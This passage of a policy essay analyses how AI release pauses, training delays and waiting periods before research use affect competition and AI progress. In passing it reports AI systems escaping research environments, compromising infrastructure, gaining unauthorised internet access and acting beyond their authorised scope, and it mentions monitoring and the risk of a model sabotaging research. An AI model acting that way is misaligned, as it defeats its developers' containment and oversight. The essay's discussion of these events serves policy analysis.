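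A Russian report, *Anthropic отложила широкий доступ к Mythos на четыре месяца из-за рисков кибератак* (2026), instead gives February as the planned release date. The difference affects the length of the pause, because developers need some time to test a newly trained model anyway. If Anthropic only finished training in February, part of the four months was ordinary preparation.

Anthropic announced Mythos in April, and an unauthorised group got into it the same day, according to Tech Trenches. Restricting access works only if the security around the model holds. *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (dpa-AFX, 2026) describes the two versions the company released in June. The public got Fable 5, which passes some sensitive requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. A limited group of security experts and infrastructure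 providers got Mythos 5, which has fewer restrictions. The pause thus ended with a new safeguard, and most customers lost very little of the model's ability.

Amodei claimed that the delay had lost Anthropic a good part of its lead, but he gave no figure, and he was defending himself against a critic, Nathan Calvin, who had accused Anthropic of caring only about winning the race. The claim is plausible if he meant the lead that customers see, because rivals had four more months to release something as good. But Anthropic had the model throughout, and a release pause does not in itself stop staff from using it, so the company may not have lost as much of its lead in research.

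On 28 September Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Shelving such a model protects customers, but OpenAI's own systems and any outsiders its agents can reach remain at risk for as long as the company runs it.

Customers could still use recent OpenAI models. The company had unveiled GPT-6 Sol six days before the report, according to Freedom Bunker's sceptical commentary *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The commentary also puts Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot published on 4 November, only 0.6 points behind the older GPT-6 Astra on the Respan Index. Other indices show larger gaps between Chinese and American models. Such comparisons leave out GPT-6.1 Astra because OpenAI never released it.

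Amodei disclosed Anthropic's second release pause in his essay of 30 November. He wrote that the company had recently "paused the general release of new frontier models (pushing back some model launches)" until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous requests. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes the passage but mistakenly says the release pause lasts six weeks. The six-week delay applies to the pretraining of a later model. Amodei gave no end date for the release pause.

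He did not name the models either. Anthropic's *Announcements* page lists the launch of Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks before the essay. Outsiders cannot tell whether these were among the delayed launches or Anthropic was holding back something stronger. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* repeats Amodei's description of the delays as costly. Tech Trenches replies that everything Anthropic needed to sell that quarter arrived on schedule.

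There is better evidence that the company had a stronger model by then. METR's estimate of faster research covered an internal model it called Model 4. thezvi points out in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the Mythos 5.2 customers can use is a variant of the earlier Model 3. METR tested an early version of Model 3 that was better at AI research than the released one. thezvi considers Models 3 and 4 reasonably close in capability. Freedom Bunker claims that both Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more capable than anything they sell, but cites only unnamed people familiar with debates inside the companies.

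A rival can easily check that a model is not on sale, but not what the developer has finished and is using internally, or whether a release is late because the developer is being cautious or is simply behind schedule. This could make a wider agreement harder to keep. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, joint pacing in the middle range of risk survives only if firms cannot hide new AI models for long, and release pauses let them hide models for longer. Embedded evaluators would help if they see the unreleased models and can tell the other parties about them.

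### Drafting

A release pause also affects competitors that advance by drafting, a term ChinaTalk borrows from cycling, where a rider close behind another faces less wind and can keep up with much less effort. A follower in AI can use the leader's outputs and proven methods, buy training data that has become cheaper, steal secrets, or hear about promising ideas at a party.

Distillation, or training on another model's outputs, is the best-known form. CNAS (2026), a US security think tank, separates legitimate uses from adversarial ones. Among the legitimate uses, Black Forest Labs distilled its own premium image model into smaller versions, and OpenAI has offered business customers tools for making custom models. American developers say Chinese companies have distilled their models on a large scale without permission. In February, Anthropic attributed about 16 million exchanges with its models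 to such campaigns, roughly 13 million of them by MiniMax. In September, it reported a campaign of 151 million exchanges by Alibaba, aimed at software engineering and long tasks.

ChinaTalk estimates the effect of all this by combining two calculations. The first is the Institute for Progress's estimate that a 16-fold advantage in computing power gives American companies a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation lets Chinese companies recover half of it, or about 6.5 months. The advantage is 16-fold even counting the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. Sixteen-fold is four doublings, so each doubling adds a little more than three months to the lead.

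The second calculation starts from the average lag of seven months that Epoch AI measured. If followers lost the 6.5 months they gain from distillation, they would be about 13.5 months behind. ChinaTalk therefore summarizes the lag as 6 to 7 months with drafting and 13 to 14 months without it.

The agreement between the two calculations is encouraging, but it depends on the lag and the computing ratio used. ChinaTalk's correction for late releases puts the real lag at about nine months. If computing power alone would produce a lag of 13 months, drafting then recovers only four. With Parrack's ratio of nine to one instead of sixteen to one, the same conversion gives a lag of just over ten months. Drafting would then account for little more than three months of catching up, or one after the correction for late releases. Parrack compares countries, whereas the institute compares companies, so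 the lower ratio is not necessarily the right one. But the value of drafting is much less certain than a figure of 6.5 months suggests.

The institute also had little direct evidence about distillation and relied on material such as DeepSeek's experiments in distilling its R1 model. ChinaTalk thinks the result is, if anything, too low, because it leaves out the other forms of drafting. For example, a company that waits a few months might buy the same training data and practice tasks as an otherwise identical competitor for a tenth of the price. It would get the same training results and could spend the savings elsewhere.

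One objection is that Chinese developers keep up by using their chips more efficiently. ChinaTalk questions this, citing Epoch AI's Anson Ho, who sees little reason why companies with few chips should find better methods sooner than companies that can run more experiments. Chinese developers have made important discoveries about efficiency, but American companies can copy those too.

### What a six-month pause does to the gap

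The visible gap between two developers is the distance between their released models. The true gap is the distance between their best models, released or not. The two gaps may be nearly equal without a release pause, but a pause makes them differ.

In this example, a follower is again six months behind a leader. The leader releases nothing new for six months while its research continues at normal speed, then releases each model six months after finishing it. If the follower works entirely alone and advances at normal speed, it reaches the leader's last released model in month 6. The visible gap is then zero, but the true gap is still six months because the leader has also advanced by six months.

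A follower that drafts does worse. In Gan's formula from the previous section, about 80 per cent of the follower's initial progress comes from the leader, and this contribution shrinks as the gap closes. Gan did not apply the formula to release pauses, but it is easy to adapt. If the follower learns only from released models, its speed depends on how far it is behind the leader's released models.

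| | Working alone: visible gap | Working alone: true gap | Drafting: visible gap | Drafting: true gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Month 6 | 0 | 6 months | 1.9 months | 7.9 months |
| Month 12 | 0 | 6 months | 4.1 months | 10.1 months |

By month 6 the follower would have fallen almost two months further behind, but to the public it would seem to have almost caught up. The visible gap would widen too once the leader started releasing models again.

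The calculation also helps with the dispute over lost revenue. If the follower works alone, any slowdown in the leader's research during the pause reduces its true lead. Against the drafting follower, the leader could work at 69 per cent of normal speed for the six months and still have a true lead of six months at the end. If drafting is that important, a leader can lose quite a lot of revenue during a release pause and still keep its lead.

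ChinaTalk reaches a similar conclusion with simpler figures. If drafting is worth six months to Chinese developers and American companies hold their models for an extra six months, the Chinese developers lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the balance may hardly change. ChinaTalk expects release delays to preserve the true gap and possibly widen it. The Institute for Progress's figures and Gan's formula give different results for very long pauses. On the Institute's figures, the follower would settle at a lag of about 13 months, however long the pause. In Gan's formula, a follower with nothing left to learn from the leader advances at only a fifth of the normal speed and falls further behind every month.

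Mythos illustrates how much the gap measured from a model's public release can differ from the gap measured from its training. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* recounts that in June Jie Tang, a co-founder of Z.ai, predicted that China would have a model as good as Mythos before the end of the year. A Chinese model that matched it in December would arrive six months after the public release of Fable 5, but ten months after Anthropic trained a model of that class. Tang was forecasting his own industry's success, so the date may be optimistic.

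### Where the estimate could fail

The table assumes that the follower has only one leader to learn from, but in reality it has several. According to Freedom Bunker, Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, while Anthropic was delaying some of its own launches. If Anthropic alone holds back a model, Chinese developers can distil Google's or OpenAI's instead, and they lose only what the missing model could do better. A release pause would deprive followers of models to distil only if all the leading American companies took part.

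Drafting can also happen without a release. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that ideas also spread when researchers gossip, change employers, or rebuild a method from public information. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, although DeepMind had published few details. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other developers soon followed. Knowing that something is possible can persuade a rival to put serious effort into it. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April, it gave rivals this knowledge two months before the public could use the model. A leader that wants a pause to preserve its true lead therefore has a reason to keep quiet about what it has built, which makes regulation harder.

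A release pause may add less than before if the leaders have already made distillation difficult. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and look for suspicious patterns of use. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that these measures have cut the data available to distillers by 90 to 99 per cent, and OpenAI says its testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54 per cent to under 1 per cent. If these defences last, competitors will gain little from training on a leader's outputs, whether or not the leader holds back its next model.

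Protections against copying a model through its outputs probably will not hold completely. Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around them, and ChinaTalk describes a Chinese grey market that resells access to Claude and sometimes sells customers' prompts and outputs too. Coding ability is particularly hard to protect. A model that works as a programmer has to show the files it edits and the tests it runs, and a rival can check the code by running it, without seeing the model's hidden reasoning. A release pause blocks even this kind of copying, so it is most useful for protecting coding, the skill that matters most for automating AI research.

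A broader assumption is that Chinese progress depends on American progress. Anthropic attributes the closeness of Chinese models to talent, loopholes in export controls and distillation, but it is an interested party and wants tighter controls. *America First*, by mtslive, argues more carefully that if Chinese developers mainly follow American models, a slowdown in the public ones would not let them take over. Amodei said in October that distillation is not a serious commercial threat to Anthropic. He is more afraid that somebody will copy a dangerous ability without the safeguards. The two claims about distillation are compatible, since a copy can help a Chinese developer without taking many of Anthropic's customers. But Anthropic both blames distillation for its rivals' progress and plays down the commercial damage, so it is not the best source for an estimate of either.

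### Who bears the cost

A leader that holds back a finished model loses sales, mainly to other leaders. American developers are so close together that a four-month pause can use up an entire commercial lead. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei called even the six-week pretraining delay "very substantial" in such a race. OpenAI and Google also have large computing resources and depend much less on drafting than Chinese developers do, so they would not fall back while Anthropic waited. ChinaTalk expects American companies to lose revenue but doubts that it would necessarily go to Chinese ones.

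If only the leader holds back releases for six months, the pause helps a follower that depends on sales. The follower's best model competes with the leader's older one during that time, and it can spend the extra income on research. A follower that relies on the leader's outputs for training also gains customers, but it loses training material. It may look stronger than ever in the sixth month and then have to compete with half a year of the leader's progress released at once.

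If every developer had to wait equally long before releasing a model, the weakest sellers would lose the most. A leader can keep selling its older models and use the new one for research, which could continue at almost full speed. A follower may have no older model that anyone wants to pay for. The burden is heaviest for a company that publishes its weights, because it cannot easily earn some money from a few trusted partners first, as Anthropic did with Mythos. Once the weights are public, it cannot take them back. A follower would therefore have good reason to refuse a common pause unless the leader also accepted a limit on what it may train.

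## Delaying the next training run

A developer that delays its next training run postpones only the start of pretraining for its next generation of models. It keeps selling its current models and can continue improving them. Anthropic adopted this limit voluntarily in the autumn of 2026. OpenAI twice stopped reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, after its models escaped the environments meant to contain them.

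Delaying the next training run suits a company with a strong current product because the delay does it little harm at first. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI needed 90 to 100 days to train GPT-4, and today's models go through months of further training and testing after the initial run. If a run starts six weeks late, customers notice nothing until months later, when the new model would have been released.

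Delaying a training run means relying on the current model for longer, and AI models age quickly. More than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the quarter before its share offering came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Anthropic had launched Fable 5.2 three weeks before Amodei announced the delay, so most of the model's first six months were still ahead. The same delay would have hurt a company much more if its best model was already five months old.

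A delay does not save much money either. Anthropic has committed to paying at least $417 billion for rented chips and servers, whether or not it trains anything. It therefore has a strong reason to use the idle chips for something else, such as serving customers, doing more reinforcement learning on existing models, or running experiments for the postponed run. When that run starts, it may use better methods than it would have on the original date.

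### The same rule, different losses

Suppose several developers agree not to start any pretraining run from 15 October to 30 November. They may continue runs already under way and start new ones from 1 December.

| Planned start | Actual start | Time lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 October | 1 October | None |
| 15 October | 1 December | 47 days |
| 1 November | 1 December | 30 days |
| 29 November | 1 December | 2 days |
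| January | January | None |

If an agreement bars companies from starting training runs in November, a company due to start on 1 November loses a month. Companies that started on 1 October or plan to start in January lose nothing, although they signed the same agreement. The lost month could shrink a company's six-month lead to five months, or leave a company that was six months behind seven months behind.

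A short ban on starting major training runs causes little delay on average. If a company starts a run every *C* days and the ban lasts *D* days, with *D* no longer than *C*, the average delay is *D*²/(2*C*) days. For a company that starts a run every six months, a 47-day ban has about a one in four chance of delaying a run, and the average delay is six days. A ban twice as long would delay the same company by 24 days on average, because the delay grows with the square of the ban's length. Short bans are therefore weak, and they are also arbitrary because they affect only the companies whose runs happen to be due. Longer bans spread the burden more evenly.

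By the same formula, a company that starts a run every three months loses twelve days on average, and one that starts a run once a year loses three. Leaders have more chips and can probably start large runs more often, so they would tend to lose more days. But a follower without a product that sells may depend entirely on its next model, and if the ban delays that model's run, the follower could go broke before training finishes.

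Companies also know their own training schedules but can only guess at their rivals'. A company that has just started a run can look generous by proposing a ban on new ones, even though its own run would continue. If the parties announce the ban in advance, a company due to start a run on 20 October has a reason to start on the 14th instead, before the ban takes effect and perhaps before its precautions are ready.

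A developer could instead wait until it meets a safety condition, whatever the date. Under Amodei's proposed law, for example, the government could block a training run that poses an unacceptable risk to the public. Lifland supports this power but expects disputed judgement calls because the science of risk assessment is immature. The burden would fall on whichever developer had the weakest precautions. That is fairer than basing the delay on the calendar, though it could still hurt small companies that cannot afford the same protection as large ones.

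### Anthropic's delay from November to January

According to the passage of Amodei's essay that StanislavKrym quotes, Anthropic decided that its next generation of models required a higher standard of security and alignment (how reliably a model behaves as its developers intend) than it had at the time, so it delayed pretraining "by at least six weeks, from November to January". Amodei wrote that the delay was mainly to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment. No incident prompted the decision. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

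Anthropic disclosed in its share prospectus on 26 October that it had delayed the pretraining of a new base model for more than a month, citing the risk that somebody would steal its weights and intellectual property. It had not yet started the run, although Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) describes the delay as a pause in training that was under way.

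Anthropic's prospectus seems to contradict itself on slowing down. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi concludes that the company would admit embedded evaluators on its own but would take the other pacing measures only if the whole industry joined in. Yet Anthropic disclosed a delay of its own in the same prospectus. The company probably did not think of the delay as pacing in October, or at least did not want investors to. It listed the delay among the risks to its business, and five weeks later Amodei described it under the heading "Pacing the Frontier".

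Amodei justifies acting alone with what he calls a Race to the Top. He argues that a company known for responsible practices attracts better recruits and customers, which pushes other companies to adopt the same practices, and that this works best for the leading company. On this reasoning, Anthropic can accept a delay that shrinks its lead, but a delay that eliminated the lead would also weaken its influence on other companies.

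Research continued during the delay, but RogerDearnaley, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, points out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. It had done something similar in the summer, after its models took unauthorised actions during tests. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company gave its pretraining researchers security work, moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams, and paused some of its training environments while it installed real-time monitoring. Product teams stopped developing new features. Such transfers may slow research more than delaying a training run does, because they take researchers away from designing the next model, while chips left idle by a delay can be put to another use within hours.

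### OpenAI's pauses in reinforcement learning

On 20 July, OpenAI discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure and responded by shutting down a service it used for training, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. It then reviewed its research jobs one by one to decide which could safely resume. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and paused some other work for longer.

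OpenAI announced the slowdown on 18 August, after the two weeks were over. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for it: the attack on Hugging Face, and early evidence that OpenAI's coming Astra model might reach the highest level of cyber capability in the company's own safety framework. OpenAI used the time to test and harden its research environments and extend its monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, because the company wanted more evidence from smaller runs that the model would behave well.

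Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI continued smaller-scale training, other research and work on products for customers during the pause. OpenAI later wrote that the pause "did not halt all research".

According to Help Net Security, after OpenAI put further restrictions on Astra in August, its chip allocation to Astra-class models fell by about 59 per cent within a week, while its allocation to other models rose by about 17 per cent, which made up for most of the fall. If "most" means more than half, Astra-class models had previously used between 22 and 37 per cent of these chips, and the total in use fell by no more than 11 per cent. Restricting one class of model therefore did not leave the chips idle, though OpenAI's research may still have suffered, since chips are less useful on second-choice projects.

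The new monitoring could slow OpenAI for longer than the pause did. OpenAI estimates that monitoring a model adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run it. In reinforcement learning, OpenAI monitors the model's attempts at tasks, which take up much of the training time. Every run will need the extra computing power, and unless OpenAI adds chips to provide it, a run with 90 days of such attempts would take about 18 days longer.

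OpenAI paused again on 20 September, after a research model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that it resumed reinforcement learning and the internal use of its frontier models on 1 October. This pause was shorter than Anthropic's delay but broader, because OpenAI's researchers also could not use their best models.

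During those eleven days, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and in OpenAI's own services, escaped from their test environments and reached the live internet. One flaw was in Brotli, a data compression tool that much of the web relies on. OpenAI said it fixed the problems before training resumed. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had found further weaknesses in an earlier review. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but neither organisation had verified this.

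The two pauses in reinforcement learning lasted 25 days in total, excluding the longer wait for the largest run. Anthropic's delay is longer, but it affects pretraining, which now uses far less computing power than reinforcement learning if SemiAnalysis's estimate is right. A day's pause in reinforcement learning therefore probably interrupts more work than a day's delay to pretraining.

### Why six weeks may postpone danger by only days

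The AI Futures Project, Lifland's forecasting group, has tried to estimate how much Anthropic's delay slows AI down. Its simulation treats AI research as a feedback loop, in which better AI models speed up the research that leads to even better ones. In outline, AI becomes more capable when a developer trains with more computing power or finds better methods. Finding better methods takes researchers, computing power for experiments and, increasingly, AI models that do part of the researchers' work.

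The group judges a policy by comparing when AI would reach certain milestones with and without it. One milestone is an AI that matches the best human researchers and so can automate AI research completely. Another is an AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. Many of the inputs are uncertain, so the group calculates a wide range of outcomes and reports the median.

Lifland writes that in this model the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. He thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. He expects more from the 14-day wait before research use that Anthropic announced at the same time, provided the company keeps to it while AI is rapidly taking over AI research.

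A simple calculation, which is not the group's own, shows how a 42-day delay can set research back by only two or three days. Suppose research continues during the delay and the only loss is that researchers get their next AI model 42 days late. If that model would make them faster by a fraction *s*, the delay sets research back by 42 × *s*/(1 + *s*) days. That is two days if the model makes research 5 per cent faster, and about three if it makes research 8 per cent faster.

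The result depends heavily on how much the next model speeds up research. If it made research 50 per cent faster, the delay would set research back 14 days. METR's estimate of how much AI has sped up Anthropic's progress suggests new models can make a large difference. But that gain built up over several models, and much of it may have come from reinforcement learning, which can continue on Anthropic's existing models.

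A company can make a lot of progress without better pretraining, as OpenAI has. In November, it published figures on how well its base models, which have been pretrained but not yet post-trained, predict text. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi finds little difference on this measure between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. A six-week delay to pretraining would hardly have mattered then. But the base models have improved quickly again since GPT-5.3, so a delay may matter more now than in 2025.

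The calculation also assumes that later runs start on time. If each generation has to wait for the one before it, the whole schedule moves back and the delay could approach six weeks. A delay that long is less likely if Anthropic uses the time to prepare, because it could then shorten the next cycle or train a better model in a cycle of the same length. But if it has moved many researchers away from capabilities work, the true delay is longer than an estimate based only on postponed pretraining.

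All of this concerns Anthropic's own progress. If OpenAI or Google would have reached a dangerous level first, starting Anthropic's next training run later does not delay when they reach it.

### What six weeks costs a competitor

Amodei called the same six weeks "very substantial" when comparing the delay with the gap between competitors. Six weeks is almost half of a three-month lead over another American company, and 12 to 23 per cent of a 6-to-12-month lead over Chinese companies.

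Delaying a training run can set back the leader's products much more than its research. Suppose a leader planned to have its next model ready on 1 June and now gets it on 13 July. For six weeks it goes without the better product it would have had, and some customers will leave for rivals' newer models. But when the new model arrives, the leader's research may be only a few days behind where it would otherwise have been, so the world may gain only a few days before AI becomes dangerous.

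Some evidence suggests that customers switch providers quickly. Yeni Şafak notes that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has kept a market lead for long. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45 per cent in the third quarter, down from 145 per cent in the second, and thezvi attributes the drop to a period when its models were weaker relative to its rivals'. If a few months of weaker models can slow growth that much, Amodei has good reason to take six weeks seriously.

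Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 per cent higher on the day he published the essay, according to WPXI, but the rise is weak evidence of the cost of the delay. The prospectus had disclosed the delay a month earlier and, as Tech Trenches points out, index funds had to buy the shares that same day.

How much a delay sets a developer back also depends on what its rivals do. RogerDearnaley argues that OpenAI had to slow down by about the same amount because of its own safety problems in the autumn. If so, Anthropic lost little ground to its closest competitor. Chinese developers did not have to slow down, but those that rely on drafting will also have to wait longer for Anthropic's next model.

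A short delay to pretraining is a poor way to slow AI down, because the leader loses weeks of commercial advantage while the danger is delayed by only days. Anthropic's main reason for a delay, however, was to have better protection in place before it had a more capable model that could be stolen or escape its control. For that purpose, the value of a six-week delay depends on how much the company improves its protection in those six weeks.

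### An original date that nobody saw

Tech Trenches objects that outsiders cannot know whether Anthropic delayed anything, because they did not see the original date in November and will not see pretraining start in January. Anthropic also decides for itself when its security and alignment are good enough.

A commenter called Archimedes raised a related suspicion under StanislavKrym's post that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one generation and be about to spend its time and chips on post-training anyway. The delay would then be a normal gap in the training cycle, and Anthropic would be like the company in the earlier example that had always planned to start in January. METR's report that Anthropic had an unreleased model, Model 4, by October fits this suspicion but does not confirm it, since a developer can pretrain one model while finishing another.

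The prospectus is the best evidence that the delay is real. Anthropic filed it before the run was due in November, and a false statement to investors can bring legal penalties. For this reason, Tech Trenches accepts that the company moved something. Another commenter, Jacob Young, expects that an employee would expose the company if it had invented the delay. These are good reasons to believe that Anthropic changed its plans, but they do not establish the length of the delay. A move from November to January could be a delay of about one to three months, and "at least six weeks" is Anthropic's own figure.

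This uncertainty would be much more damaging in an agreement between competitors. A company that promised to start every run six weeks later than planned could set its planned dates six weeks earlier. An embedded evaluator could prevent this only by seeing the schedule before the company had a reason to change it.

Rivals can check compliance with a ban on starting large training runs between fixed dates without knowing each other's plans. They only have to find out whether a large run started during the ban. But the parties would have to define a new run carefully. Otherwise a company could start a small run just before the ban, expand it after the ban begins and claim that it was continuing an old run.

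## Limiting the use of AI to build its successor

A developer's newest model helps its staff build the next one, and a better model helps them more. Some proposals for a slowdown target this loop. A waiting period bars a developer from using a new model for AI research for a set time after training, but lets it keep training and releasing models as before. An AI R&D compute cap is broader, because it limits all the computing power a developer may use for AI research and development, including the power to run AI models that do research.

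Hardly anyone proposes to ban all use of AI to build its successor. In the passage that Lifland quotes, Amodei says that AI companies have for years used models to speed up calculations on their chips and to write code that filters data. At the other extreme is what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor, which builds the next, while humans neither intervene nor understand what is happening. He thinks AI may soon be capable of this and that no company should do it. It is difficult to decide where to draw the line between the two.

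The Institute for Progress would draw the line by activity, specifying which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and setting thresholds for them. Companies that passed a threshold would have incentives to move staff and computing power to safer work or to wider use of existing AI. But Fist, Khan and colleagues, who summarise the institute's case in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, are unsure how much automated research will speed up capabilities. If the effect is very small, limiting this research will achieve very little.

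### How much AI already speeds up AI research

The best public evidence is METR's review of Anthropic, which estimated that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute records and internal surveys, and held about 15 interviews with staff. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes the main measurement: scores on Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

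METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly assists human researchers and rarely contributes entirely on its own, although METR saw signs that this would soon change. METR found no bottleneck that would stop further progress within twelve months, but it changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the review.

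METR's estimate that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the speed-up gives a rough idea of how much a limit on the loop could achieve today. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, then without that extra help the company would work at 1.2 times its old pace, which is 40 per cent slower than now. At the bottom of METR's range, where the pace is 1.3 times the old one, it would be 18 per cent slower, and at the top, where the pace has tripled, 53 per cent slower. These figures leave out any help that AI gave before October 2025, and the 80 per cent estimate is very uncertain.

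The doubling may also be partly an artefact. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports two of METR's own doubts. The index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement, and Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR also thinks causes other than AI played a large part in the speed-up in late 2025. One may be better training of reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to these models. But reasoning models first appeared in 2024, within METR's comparison period, so their arrival alone cannot explain why progress sped up again a year later.

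Anthropic's first published estimates were lower than METR's because METR's figure includes newer, unreleased models. According to thezvi, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its technical report on Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 times in the one on Haiku 5.5. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also compared Anthropic's public August risk report with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public version understated the acceleration.

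Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted many of METR's conclusions. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement that AI is speeding up the company's research but that "it’s hard to say exactly how much". He defended the heavy redactions partly by arguing that the details could show other developers how to go faster. That is a fair reason, but the secrecy means competitors would be negotiating a limit on the loop without seeing how it works at the leading company.

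The most dramatic productivity figures deserve the least weight. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic staff with access to its best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as without AI. METR considers these informal polls very weak evidence. In an earlier survey, METR (2026) explained that one source of bias is that people use AI for extra tasks that it does quickly but that they would not otherwise have thought worth doing. In the same month, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report for relying on a small, badly framed staff survey and for overlooking that AI could considerably speed up research before automating all of it.

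Anthropic says its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates from this that coding agents alone more than double what a researcher gets done. The calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, and some of his colleagues disagree with him. Even if he is right, a company whose researchers are twice as productive does not necessarily progress twice as fast, because the researchers still have to wait for experiments to run.

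### Waiting periods

Amodei's proposed waiting period would work as follows.

1. A developer finishes training a frontier model that is significantly more capable than earlier ones.
2. For 60 to 90 days, it may not use the model to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. Its researchers can carry on with older models.
3. After that, the new model can join the research. A qualified agency could make the period much longer for later models.

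Anthropic is trying out a shorter version. For the first 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model for research meant to help develop later ones, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* adds that Anthropic may lengthen the period, and that Amodei thinks even a short delay prevents a new model from starting on its successor immediately. He also said the company had delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model.

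The difference between 14 and 90 days is large compared with how often Anthropic finishes models. According to The Indian Express, it completed training on three unreleased models between July and October: Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August and September, and Model 4 in September and October. With a 14-day wait, researchers would have had each model well before Anthropic finished training the next. With a 90-day wait, they could not have used a model finished in mid-July until mid-October, by which time Anthropic had finished Model 3 and finished or nearly finished Model 4.

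The AI Futures Project has estimated how much such waits would delay the arrival of an AI that fully automates AI research and one that can do nearly all white-collar work.

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

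These are medians of wide distributions, from the same simulation in which Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay had an effect of two or three days. For the longer wait, Lifland assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement to a model, which he calls generous. The estimate for 14 days assumes that the developer follows the rule the whole time AI is taking over AI research. He thinks the longer wait is helpful but would prefer an even longer one.

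The 14 days do more than the six weeks because the six-week delay happens once and affects only pretraining, whereas a waiting period applies again to each new model, including those that improve through reinforcement learning. Suppose each new model makes research 25 per cent faster than the last. A 60-day wait then sets research back 12 days per model, by the same formula as for the six-week delay. Over five models that adds up to 60 days, by which time research is about three times as fast as at the start.

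When the improvements are many and small, the total delay is roughly *w* × ln *K*, where *w* is the length of the wait and *K* is the factor by which research speeds up over the whole period. This formula is a simplification and not the group's method, but it fits the group's estimates fairly well. With a 14-day wait, a two-week delay implies that research becomes about 2.7 times as fast before AI research is fully automated, and a four-week delay implies that it becomes about 7.4 times as fast before the later milestone. With the same factors, a 60-to-90-day wait would cause a delay of two to three months to the first milestone and four to six months to the second, slightly more than the group reports.

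If AI turns out to help less, and research becomes only 20 per cent faster from now on, the formula implies that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay progress by just 11 to 16 days. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* counts this as an advantage, since people who doubt that AI will greatly speed up its own development can accept the rule because they would expect little delay from it.

That essay, published in August, proposed a much longer wait. Companies would do AI research only with models that had finished training perhaps nine months earlier. This would slow progress and delay when a model could sabotage research or shape its successor to serve its own aims. The public would also probably get new models before the developer's own researchers could use them, whereas in a release pause the researchers get them first.

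A waiting period depends on a workable definition of a new model. Amodei's version covers models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could make a model a third better through ten improvements of 3 per cent each, none of them significant alone. Regulators could prevent this by comparing each version with the last one that had completed its wait. They would also have to cover versions that researchers use before training ends. A rival could not see from outside which model a developer's researchers were using, so checking compliance would require someone with access to internal records.

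### The exemption for safety work

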